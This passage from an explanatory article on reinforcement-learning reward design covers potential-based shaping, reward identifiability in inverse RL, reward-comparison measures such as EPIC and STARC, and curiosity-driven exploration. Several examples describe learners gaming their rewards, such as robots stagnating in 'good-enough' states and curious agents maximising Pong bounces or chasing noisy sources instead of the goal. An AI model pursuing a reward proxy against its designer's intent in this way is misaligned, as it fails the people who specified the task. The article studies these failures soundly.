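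Their potential also changes during training, because it comes from a model that keeps learning. Earlier proofs had assumed a fixed potential, and *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the guarantee to changing ones. The shaping reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each potential is the one that applied when the learner arrived in that state. On leaving, the learner gives back exactly what it received on arrival. If the designer used the latest potential for both terms, a learner could gain reward whenever a state's potential fell while the learner was there. With a changing potential, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values.

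Others have tried to turn any advice into a changing potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in one such method, which learned a potential for each combination of state and action from advice such as "+1 for moving right or down". The method can change which policy is best, although its inventors believed that starting all the potentials at zero prevented this. When the added rewards are summed from the current moment onward, the potential at that moment remains in the total. By then it differs between actions, so it can change the learner's choice. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the mistake and found that good advice then no longer sped up learning. They propose leaving the reward unchanged and steering the learner's choices towards the advice at first, with an influence that fades to zero.

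The last condition is that γ in the shaping reward must match the discount factor that the learner uses for its return. Designers often leave it out and pay the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The "Warmer-Colder" reward in *FindView* has this form. The plain difference can be split into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The expression in brackets is the safe shaping reward. The rest is a small reward at each step for being in a state with a high potential. If γ = 0.99, it equals 1% of that potential.

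### Does lingering beat finishing?

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) train robots on jobs such as inserting parts and folding clothes, using a model that estimates progress from camera images on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that a robot rewarded by the plain difference in progress will fall into a "semantic trap", where it learns to reach a state of high progress and stay there without completing the task.

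For an episode of T steps, they derive a return of

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T).

They then let T grow without limit, so that the last term disappears and only the wages remain (apart from the constant −Φ(s₀)). The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that lingering beats finishing. In an episode that ends, the last term equals the wages the robot would earn by staying at its final level of progress for ever. Finishing at 1 is therefore as good as staying at 1 for ever, which is better than staying at 0.9 for ever.

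A robot rewarded for changes in progress earns nothing for staying at 0.9 and 0.1 for moving from 0.9 to 1. Lingering can earn more reward than finishing only if some other condition holds, and the rules for ending an episode matter a lot.

| What happens when the robot tries to finish | Finishing from 0.9 | Lingering at 0.9 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends, final progress counts as 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
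| Episode continues, robot stays at 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Episode ends, final potential is zero, no reward for completion | −0.9 | 0 |
| Episode ends, final potential is zero, completion earns 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| As in the first row, but 15% of attempts ruin the job for good | −0.05 | 0 |

The third row combines the plain difference with a final potential of zero and gives no reward for success, so the robot loses its accumulated progress by finishing. The last row assumes that a failed attempt sends progress permanently to 0. The expected reward for an attempt is then 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.9 = −0.05, so the robot does better to hold the part above the hole unless its chance of success is above 90%. Under a true reward given only for completion, any chance of success would justify an attempt, because holding the part there would never earn a reward. Tan and colleagues describe this case, in which a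 robot prefers a safe state to "potentially risky trajectories", but their derivation does not include risk.

On three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without the potential-based form. Tan and colleagues report that the robots without it reached "good-enough" states and stagnated. Risky final movements or errors in the progress estimates near the end of a task could explain this. The experiment is good evidence for using the potential-based form with these robots, but it doesn't establish that the reward for high progress caused the failures.

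The guarantee is also narrower here than it seems. The robot gets its completion reward of 1 when the model estimates progress of at least 0.95, so the theorem preserves whichever policy is best at getting the estimate to that level. If the model misclassifies a near miss as success, shaping in the correct form won't correct the error.

### Slow learning and dead ends

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, so it should mainly speed up learning. The simulations in *Robo-Dopamine* fit this. Robots trained with shaping reached a final success rate of 81.0%, compared with 79.9% for robots rewarded only for completion. But the shaped robots needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of their final success rate, while the others needed 560.

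The theorem doesn't guarantee this speed-up, and a correct potential can even discourage correct steps. In a corridor of 20 cells, with γ = 0.9 and the cell number as the potential, a step from cell 15 to cell 16 has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 16 − 15 = −0.6. Stepping back has a shaping reward of −2.4, but if the learner's Q-values start at zero and it tries the correct step first, it then rates that step below the untried step back.

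Using minus the distance as the potential makes every forward step positive, but it also rewards a learner for staying put. In the six-cell corridor, a learner in cell 0 that keeps bumping into the left wall gets 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5 each time. Müller and Kudenko show that continuous potentials always give the wrong sign to some small changes, either forwards or backwards. The wrong signs don't affect the best policy, but they can mislead a learner for a long time.

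Dead ends close to the goal are a more serious problem. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) trained learners to get through mazes. At the end of each episode, a learner got 1 if it had reached the goal and minus its remaining distance if it hadn't. The best policy under this reward is to reach the goal, since every other final position scores lower, even though the reward isn't potential-based. Yet learners trained on it with PPO, a widely used algorithm, never reached the goal. In one maze, they stayed in a corridor near the goal because every small change to their route left them farther away at the end.

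A learner rewarded for getting closer to a goal can get stuck even when it could reach the goal without ever moving further from it. In one such task, the learner moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. Early in training it switched pixels almost at random, which usually made the copy worse, so it soon learned not to touch them. In a building task in the video game Minecraft, learners stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes, apparently for the same reason.

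Trott and colleagues avoided this by running each learner twice from the same start and with the same goal. Each run is rewarded for ending near the goal and away from where the other run ended, so two runs that end in the same dead end get less reward. The method also leaves the more successful run out of training unless it reached the goal or ended close to the other run. With these changes, the learners found the goal in every run in both mazes. In very long U-shaped mazes, though, success depended heavily on the distance within which two runs counted as close.

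Potential-based shaping has a similar weakness. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance, Wiewiora's result means that a Q-learner starts with high value estimates for the cells just behind the wall. It can correct them only by spending enough time there for the estimates to fall, and then trying a route that looks worse. The theorem describes the best policy but gives no limit on how long a learner will take to find it.

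### A running robot

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used small grids and simple machines. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turn on command. All the learners got the same basic rewards for following the commands and moving smoothly. Some also got rewards for keeping the body upright, holding it at a height of 0.6 metres and keeping the legs symmetrical. Jeon and colleagues gave these extra rewards either directly, for good posture at every step, or as a potential, for improvements in posture.

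The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher score on the basic rewards. Its results varied less across ten training runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 when the extra rewards were given directly and 2.03 without them. It was also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the size of the extra rewards from a tenth to ten times the normal value, the potential-based learners changed little. When large extra rewards were given directly, the robot concentrated on its posture and ran worse, particularly when the reward was for staying upright, since a runner's body naturally leans and sways.

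They didn't use the exact form from the theorem because training became unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward. Instead, they rewarded the plain difference while the learner went on discounting at 0.99. By the split given earlier, this is the safe form plus a direct reward for proximity at one hundredth of the size. That direct reward is so small that even a tenfold increase would matter little, which may be part of why tuning was so easy.

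Without the extra rewards, the robot ran with its legs turned inwards, and both versions of the rewards corrected this. Training without them had probably got stuck on a gait that wasn't the best policy, since the potential-based learners also scored higher on the basic rewards. That would make the correction consistent with the theorem that a potential can't change the best policy.

Jeon and colleagues recommend potentials, but they note that most successful work on robots has added rewards directly. This is partly because a reward that depends only on the robot's current posture is easy to write, and the designer doesn't have to keep track of previous potentials or treat the end of each episode specially. Behboudian and colleagues also point out that some advice is hard to express as a potential.

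A designer may also want to change the best policy. Rewards for commanded speed and smooth movement don't cover everything an engineer wants from a running robot. If the engineer cares about straight legs for their own sake, rewarding them directly makes them part of the goal, whereas a potential-based bonus would at most help the robot find them. This corrects an incomplete reward, but the robot may neglect running to keep its legs straight.

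Potential-based shaping is the safer choice when the designer already has a reward that covers what matters, but it can't supply that reward. If the prize in the corridor is worth nothing, finishing from cell 4 and shuttling forever both have a return of exactly 1, so the learner gains nothing by taking the last step.

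## What a safe cue can and cannot reveal about the goal

When the prize in the corridor was worthless, a potential-based cue gave the learner no reason to take the last step. The same is true in every environment, by an argument derived here from the shaping theorem. A cue is *safe* if adding it to the true reward never changes which policies are best.

1. A cue that is safe in every environment and for every true reward must be potential-based.
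2. If the learner never receives the true reward, a potential-based cue gives every policy the same return, −Φ(start).
3. So, taken as payment, a cue that is always safe expresses no preference for the goal.

The first premise is the converse that Ng and colleagues proved. The second follows because the shaping rewards cancel along any walk and, with the true reward set to zero, there are no other rewards. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare the shaping to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed for a trip depends only on where it starts and ends. They also prove the reverse, that if all endless walks from the same state earn the same total, the rewards must come from a potential.

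The corridor example supports the second premise. The potential is again minus the number of steps to the prize, γ is 0.9, and the prize is worth nothing.

| Walk from cell 0 | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the prize | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 5 |
| Shuttling between cells 0 and 1 for ever | 1.4, −0.5, 1.4, −0.5, … | 5 |
| Bumping into the left wall for ever | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … | 5 |

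A tie leaves it to chance whether the learner reaches the prize. Suppose a Q-learner's estimates all start at zero and it always picks the action with the highest estimate. If it happens to try "right" first in every cell, it reaches the prize and keeps going there. If it tries "left" first in cell 0, it gets 0.5, which raises the estimate for "left" above that for the untried "right", so it keeps bumping into the wall forever.

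*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes shaping as a supplement to the task reward, but here the learner gets no task reward.

### What breaks the tie

The first premise requires a cue to be safe in every environment, but a designer often knows something about the actual one. Jenner and colleagues show that this partial knowledge changes little. Even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 4, the safe cues are still the potential-based ones. Their proof requires that wherever two different states could come next, it must be possible that the learner has actions that let it choose between them.

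Even when the environment is fully known, a cue that is safe for every true reward can't favour some policies over others. Suppose a cue did, and the true reward were minus half the cue. The best policies would be those with the lowest return from the cue. Adding the cue would change the reward to plus half the cue, so the best policies would become those with the highest return from it. This argument holds in any environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a fixed environment, all policies get the same return from a cue only if it consists of a potential-based part and a part that averages out to zero over the possible results of each action.

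The same reasoning applies to a learner that can follow only some policies. More kinds of cue are safe for this learner, because a cue still has to score policies equally, but only the ones the learner can follow.

To break the tie, the designer has to know something about the true reward. If the designer is sure that the learner should walk right, they can give a penalty of 1 for every step left (bumps included) and nothing for steps right. "Always right" is then the only policy that avoids all penalties, and the learner walks to the prize without ever getting a reward for it. But if the true reward were 0.5 for each step left, the penalty would outweigh it. The always-safe cue is neutral because it has to suit both designers who want the learner to reach the prize and designers who want the learner to stay away from it.

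The second premise also fails if an episode ends in a state with a non-zero potential. After T steps, the return is

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If the potential is the cell number, including 5 for the prize itself, walking straight to the prize has a return of 0.9⁵ × 5, or about 2.95. Wasting two steps lowers this to 2.39, and never arriving gives 0. The cue now acts as a goal in itself, giving the learner a reason to reach the prize quickly. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves final potentials non-zero and relies on the rest of its training procedure to recover the best policy.

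Leaving γ out of the shaping reward has a similar but weaker effect, because it adds a small reward for being near the goal. Many cues used in practice favour the goal for one of these two reasons, and to that extent the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Reconstructing the potential

A learner that gains nothing by following a safe cue can still learn a lot by writing the payments down. Suppose it knows γ and knows that the payments have the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Bumping into the left wall takes it from cell 0 to cell 0 and pays 0.5. So 0.9Φ(0) − Φ(0) = 0.5, which gives Φ(0) = −5. Each later payment then gives the next potential, because

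Φ(s′) = (F + Φ(s))/γ.

The learner receives 1.4 for the step to cell 1, so Φ(1) = (1.4 − 5)/0.9 = −4. Repeating the calculation for each later cell, it finds −3, −2, −1 and 0 at the prize.

The learner can do this without a wall by shuttling between cells 1 and 2. The rewards alternate between 1.3 and −0.6, and their discounted sum would be 4 if the shuttling went on forever. By the second premise, that sum is −Φ(1), so Φ(1) is −4. Without discounting, the rewards determine only the differences between potentials, but these are enough to find the highest one.

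The learner can then guess that the peak marks the goal. The cue thus provides information about where in the corridor the goal is likely to be, but its reward gives the learner no incentive to go there.

Guessing that the goal is where the potential peaks relies on what designers usually do, because the theorem allows a potential to peak anywhere. The guess can fail even with a sensible designer. Suppose the potential equals the cell number from 0 to 4 and drops to zero at the prize in cell 5, because the rule for final states requires that zero to keep the cue safe. The learner reconstructs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 and concludes that the goal is cell 4, unless it knows the rule and allows for it.

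Other potentials reveal only part of the goal. In the grid where a learner had to collect four flags in order, the potential depended only on the number of flags collected. The rewards based on it would reveal the order of the flags, but not where to go after the fourth.

### When the cue and the reward arrive as one number

So far, the learner has seen the cue by itself. In ordinary shaping, it receives only the sum of the true reward and the cue, and can't tell how much comes from each.

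If the prize is worth 1 and the potential is ideal (each cell's value under the best policy), the total reward is 0 for every step right and negative for every step left. A second designer who had no interest in the prize and only wanted to penalise steps left by those amounts would give the learner the same rewards. In general, for any function Ψ of the state, moving γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) from the cue to the true reward leaves the total unchanged.

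A learner whose only objective is to maximise its return loses nothing by this, but it can no longer infer the designer's estimate of distance from the rewards.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An observer who sees only behaviour has even less information. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Suppose we watch a walker go straight to cell 5 and want to know why.

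If the walker always takes the best action, many different rewards can fit its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the extreme case of a constant reward, which fits any behaviour because it makes every action equally good. They describe how Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with this in 2000 by working out the whole class of rewards that fit the behaviour, then picking the one that most separated the observed policy from its alternatives. The choice within that class comes from the method, not from the behaviour.

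Mistakes make behaviour more informative. If the walker takes an action less often the worse it is, we can infer from the frequencies how much it prefers one action to another. But we still can't infer the potential, because a potential-based cue lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s). The differences between actions don't change, and behaviour depends only on those differences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, for two standard models of such noisy choice, perfect knowledge of the policy determines everything about the reward except the potential-based part and the part that averages out over random outcomes.

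Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits. They assume a walker that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight λ. If π(a|s) is the frequency with which it takes action a in state s, then for any function v at all, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly this behaviour, and v is the walker's value function. There is one free number per state. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the frequencies in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1).

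Suppose the walker steps right 90% of the time in every cell, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Setting v to zero gives a reward of −0.11 for each step right and −2.30 for each step left. Under this reward, the walker doesn't care about the prize and just dislikes going left. Another choice of v gives a reward of 1 for the prize, 0 for other steps right and about −2.19 for steps left. Both rewards produce the same behavior. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly set v to zero, which amounts to assuming that the walker never looks ahead.

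For the same reason, somebody watching a fully trained learner couldn't tell whether its designer had used a safe cue.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Watching the same walker with a lower discount factor, such as γ = 0.5, can separate the two explanations. If the walker dislikes going left, it still steps right 90% of the time everywhere, because it never looked ahead. If it wants the prize, it now steps right about 95% of the time in cell 4, where a step left delays the prize by two steps and cuts its value to a quarter. In cell 0, it still steps right about 90% of the time, because the prize is too far away to matter much.

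Cao and colleagues prove a general result: if two agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in the effects of their actions, and the two situations are different enough, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The observer must know both discount factors, λ and the effects of every action. If the two situations are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

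A change in the environment also matters because the unknown part of f contains an average over where each action led in the old environment. If someone installs a trapdoor in cell 2, a reward learned before then may no longer predict what the walker will do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that when rewards depend on where an action leads, data from one environment can leave the reward completely unconstrained for any action that works differently in the next.

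Another approach, taken by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state. This usually rules out potential-based cues, which also depend on the next state. According to Cao and colleagues, Fu, Luo and Levine didn't state precisely what their result requires of the available actions. In the corrected version for environments without randomness, two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either in a single step. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states.

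The corridor passes this test only because of its left wall. A step from cell 2 leads to cell 1 or 3, which links those two odd cells, and a step from cell 3 likewise links cells 2 and 4. Only cell 0, where the learner can move to cell 1 or stay put, links an even cell to an odd one. A ring with an even number of cells has no such link, so a designer could add c to the reward in every even cell and subtract c/γ in every odd one without changing anyone's behavior.

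The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is powerful because it rules out the form that a safe cue takes. If the reward did contain such a cue, there may be no state-only reward that fits the behaviour.

Even when a reward can be identified in theory, a method may fail to find it in practice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) tested the state-only method of Fu, Luo and Levine in a maze. The method imitated the behaviour but didn't find a reward that could reproduce it. Measured by the true reward, the policy trained alongside the learned reward had an average return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on the learned reward averaged −27.3.

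### Asking for other kinds of feedback

An observer who can ask questions may be able to learn about the potential directly, commonly by asking which of two walks a person prefers. If both are complete walks from the start, a potential-based cue usually cancels out of the comparison. If they are fragments, the cue adds γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) to the value of each, so it can affect which one the person prefers. For example, someone who values only the prize has no preference between one step from cell 0 to cell 1 and one bump into the wall, but someone whose reward includes the cue prefers the step, which is worth 1.4 compared with 0.5 for the bump.

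Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments can determine the reward for every possible move. The result requires unlimited data and people who make errors at a known rate that depends on how close the two options are. Error-free answers would reveal less, because they show only which option is better, not by how much.

In practice, a learner gets only a limited amount of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of a robot's path and emergency stops. Each answer excludes some reward functions. With five answers of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because each demonstrated action has to be at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited answers, comparisons left the smallest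 range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

No amount of feedback in a single environment removed all the ambiguity about the reward. Larian and colleagues therefore have a teacher first choose environments that expose different parts of the reward, then choose informative feedback within each. With the same amount of feedback, learners taught this way did better in new environments than learners whose teacher spread the feedback uniformly. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, so it can't identify a goal that depends on other features.

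### Comparing rewards with the cue removed

Comparing a learned reward function with another by their raw numbers is misleading. A prize of 1 with no cue gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 along the corridor, and the same prize with the distance cue gives 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 2, although the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that removes the cue first. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

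R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. For a pure cue, the average reward for leaving state s is a constant minus Φ(s). Subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s) in the original reward, the corresponding average for s′ cancels γΦ(s′), and the last term removes the constant. The result is zero for every move.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites. In one small grid, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between two rewards with the same best policy. That distance was informative because the two rewards had different best policies when the learner sometimes slipped in the wrong direction.

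The measured distance between two rewards depends on which moves the engineer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one in their maze except near a false goal, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. On moves from a random walker, which rarely reached that area, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017. Adding moves from an expert, so that the sample covered more of the maze, raised the distance to 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly, with an average return of −30.4.

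EPIC also uses the rewards of moves that can't happen, such as a jump across the corridor. A learned reward hasn't been trained on these moves, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that its values for them are inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative measure, DARD, that takes into account which moves are possible.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues found a different fault: EPIC can report a distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way in every environment. Their own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), gives zero exactly when the two rankings agree in the environment in question. One version picks any fixed policy, works out its value function V under the reward, and replaces the reward with

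E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

This works because every policy has the same value, −Φ(s), under a pure cue, so subtracting any one policy's value removes the cue completely. STARC then scales the results to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, following one can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the other. If the distance is large, there are two policies for which choosing by one reward would lose a large share of that gap under the other. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, the version above had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

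The distance between two rewards is less exact when estimated from samples. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared several rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. Adding a random potential-based cue to the true reward should give a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. This order is correct, but an engineer who saw only the 0.90 couldn't conclude that the cue was harmless.

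## Curiosity when no cue is given

If nobody calls out "warmer" or "colder", a searcher can still do better than wandering at random by looking in places they haven't tried. A learning program can do something similar with an *intrinsic reward*, which it computes from its own experience and adds to any reward from outside.

### Novelty and surprise

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the learner has been somewhere. Each time it enters a state s, it gets a bonus of

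1/n(s) or 1/√n(s),

where n(s) is the number of visits to s so far. With the second formula, the first visit is worth 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. In the six-cell corridor, a learner that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 earns less and less by it, and soon cell 4, which still offers a full point, becomes more attractive. The beeper, by contrast, pays the same for the thousandth step forward as for the first.

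Counting breaks down when the states are camera pictures or video game screens, because the learner hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward prediction errors instead. Their learner predicts what each action will lead to, and the reward grows with its mistake:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

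Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises the next screen, φ̂(s′) is the learner's prediction of that list, and η scales the reward. A familiar room is easy to predict, so the learner gets almost no reward for visiting it.

If the learner had to predict every pixel rather than a summary of the screen, leaves moving in a breeze would never stop surprising it. Pathak and colleagues therefore train the summary on a second task, working out from two successive screens which action the learner took between them. The leaves don't help with this task, so the summary tends to omit them.

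They tested the method in a nine-room maze based on the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. From a start 270 steps away, a learner without curiosity never found it, while the curious one learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious learner succeeded in two runs out of three. When white noise covered 40% of the picture, the curious learner still got a perfect score from the nearer start, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

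Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, don't ask the learner to predict the future at all. They take a neural network f with random weights and never train it, so it turns each screen x into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the learner has seen. The reward is the remaining error,

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

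The numbers have no meaning, but f̂ predicts them accurately only for screens like those it was trained on, so its error is a rough measure of how often the learner has seen similar screens.

None of these formulas includes the goal. They depend only on where the learner has been and how well its networks predict. If the designer replaced the prize in cell 5 with a trap, the bonus for entering that cell would not change.

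In this respect, machine curiosity differs from much of what people mean by the word. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) discusses *specific* curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information, such as how a dark stain got onto a wall in a detective story. This curiosity ends when the reader finds out. Infotaxis is closer to it, since it searches for one fact, the location of the source. A learner rewarded for novelty isn't looking for a particular fact, and its reward for visiting the prize fades as it would for any other cell that becomes familiar.

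### Playing without the score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., simulated physics tasks and mazes. In the main experiments, the learners were rewarded only for prediction error and never saw the game's score.

Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals a lot about the task. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a reward of 1 for every moment the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

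The curious learner outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when its summaries were trained with Pathak and colleagues' method (the paper also gives this figure as 71%), and in 70% when they came from an untrained network. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of learners trained on the score. In a larger training run on Super Mario Bros., the curious learner discovered 11 different levels.

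Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are responsible for much of this success. A designer who wants players to keep going puts new scenery and challenges further along the intended path, so a learner that seeks novelty tends to follow that path. On this account, the layout of the game is itself a proximity cue, even though nobody labels a new screen "warmer".

Even the rules for dying can reveal the designer's intention. When a Breakout player runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall of bricks, which the learner has seen many times and can predict. The learner therefore gets more reward by staying alive, even without a penalty for dying.

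The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, as it could have by moving the new things in a game away from the intended path. Some results fit it. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious learner did worse than random play, which could happen where novelty has little to do with the score. In Pong, it maximised bounces rather than points, and when curious learners controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

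Good level design can't explain everything, however. A simulated ant-like robot on a track developed a movement resembling walking, although nobody had arranged a series of discoveries for it. Moving presumably gave it views that were harder to predict than those it had lying still.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of keys, doors and traps, seeking novelty leads a learner along only part of the designer's path. Learners rewarded only for novelty, using random network distillation, consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. In one setting, four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700, while human players average 4,753. The learners scored points because they had to collect keys, which earn points, to enter new rooms.

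The last room of the level is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, so to reach the last room the player must leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward. Even learners that received both the score and the curiosity bonus rarely found the solution by chance, because saving a key didn't earn them enough to offset the points they lost.

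### The noisy television

Prediction error has another weakness that doesn't depend on the designer's layout. Suppose cell 0 of the corridor contains a television, and pressing a button switches it to one of eight channels at random. The reward is the *surprisal* of what the learner sees, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the learner gave to that outcome. A learner that knows the odds still earns −log₂(1/8) = 3 for every press. With γ = 0.9, pressing the button forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so the learner has no reason to leave for a prize worth 1.

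Burda and colleagues built a version of this in their large-scale study. The learner started in the first room of a nine-room maze and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the farthest room. Without curiosity, it never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, though in long runs the learner sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

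The test used both trained and random summaries, and performance fell with both. Training a summary to recover the learner's actions had worked against white noise, which the learner couldn't influence. This helps less with a television that the learner controls by remote, because a change of channel reveals the learner's action and is therefore what the summary is trained to keep.

The problem also appeared without a television in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, where Burda and colleagues compared their method with a reward for errors in predicting the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner with this reward ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the learner's previous action at random, so at the boundary the learner could not reliably predict which room it would see next.

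| Average final score | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 2,497 | 105 |
| Score plus errors in predicting the next screen | 400 | 33 |
| Score plus random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 |

In both games, the learner rewarded for failing to predict the next screen scored lower than the one with no curiosity. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar case from a project to train a program to play Pokémon, where the constantly changing look of the bushes caused the trouble.

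Random network distillation avoids the trap because its target depends only on the current screen, so the learner has no random outcome to guess. A learner with an eight-channel television would soon know all eight pictures. But once a learner using this method had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often started playing with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the learner's experience.

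Another remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the learner for improving its predictions. Watching the television would then earn nothing, because its average surprisal stays at 3 however long the learner watches. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure this improvement, and Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods needed too much computation to use at scale.

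### Rewarding something other than the goal

A curiosity bonus rewards things that the designer may not care about at all. This can still be the designer's best choice. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. The designer has a score F for everything that the learner does in its lifetime, its history h. The *optimal reward* is the one that produces the highest average score:

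r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the history of a particular learner that learns from r, and the average covers all the environments it might face. The designer could simply pay out the score itself as the reward. That is one of the candidates in the search, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that, and it may do better.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a simulated bird that eats worms. The bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the right-hand end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on it. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

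The bird plans far ahead, but with a faulty model. It assumes that what it sees now is all it needs to know, so it can't keep track of which corridors it has just checked. It predicts the result of an action from how often each result has followed that action before, and it assumes that an action it has never tried will change nothing.

Suppose the bird is rewarded only for eating and has found its first worm in the top corridor. Its model now predicts some chance of a worm whenever the bird enters the end of that corridor. Each visit without a worm lowers that estimate, but never to zero, and the model predicts no worms anywhere else. So the bird keeps returning to the top corridor, while the new worm is in one of the other two.

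Sorg and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and repeating one last taken 100 steps ago earns 0.99. The researchers searched for the best weights by simulating birds with different rewards and counting the worms they ate. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus.

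| Bird | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions it hasn't taken recently | 745 |
| Keeps track of the corridors it has checked | 1,153 |

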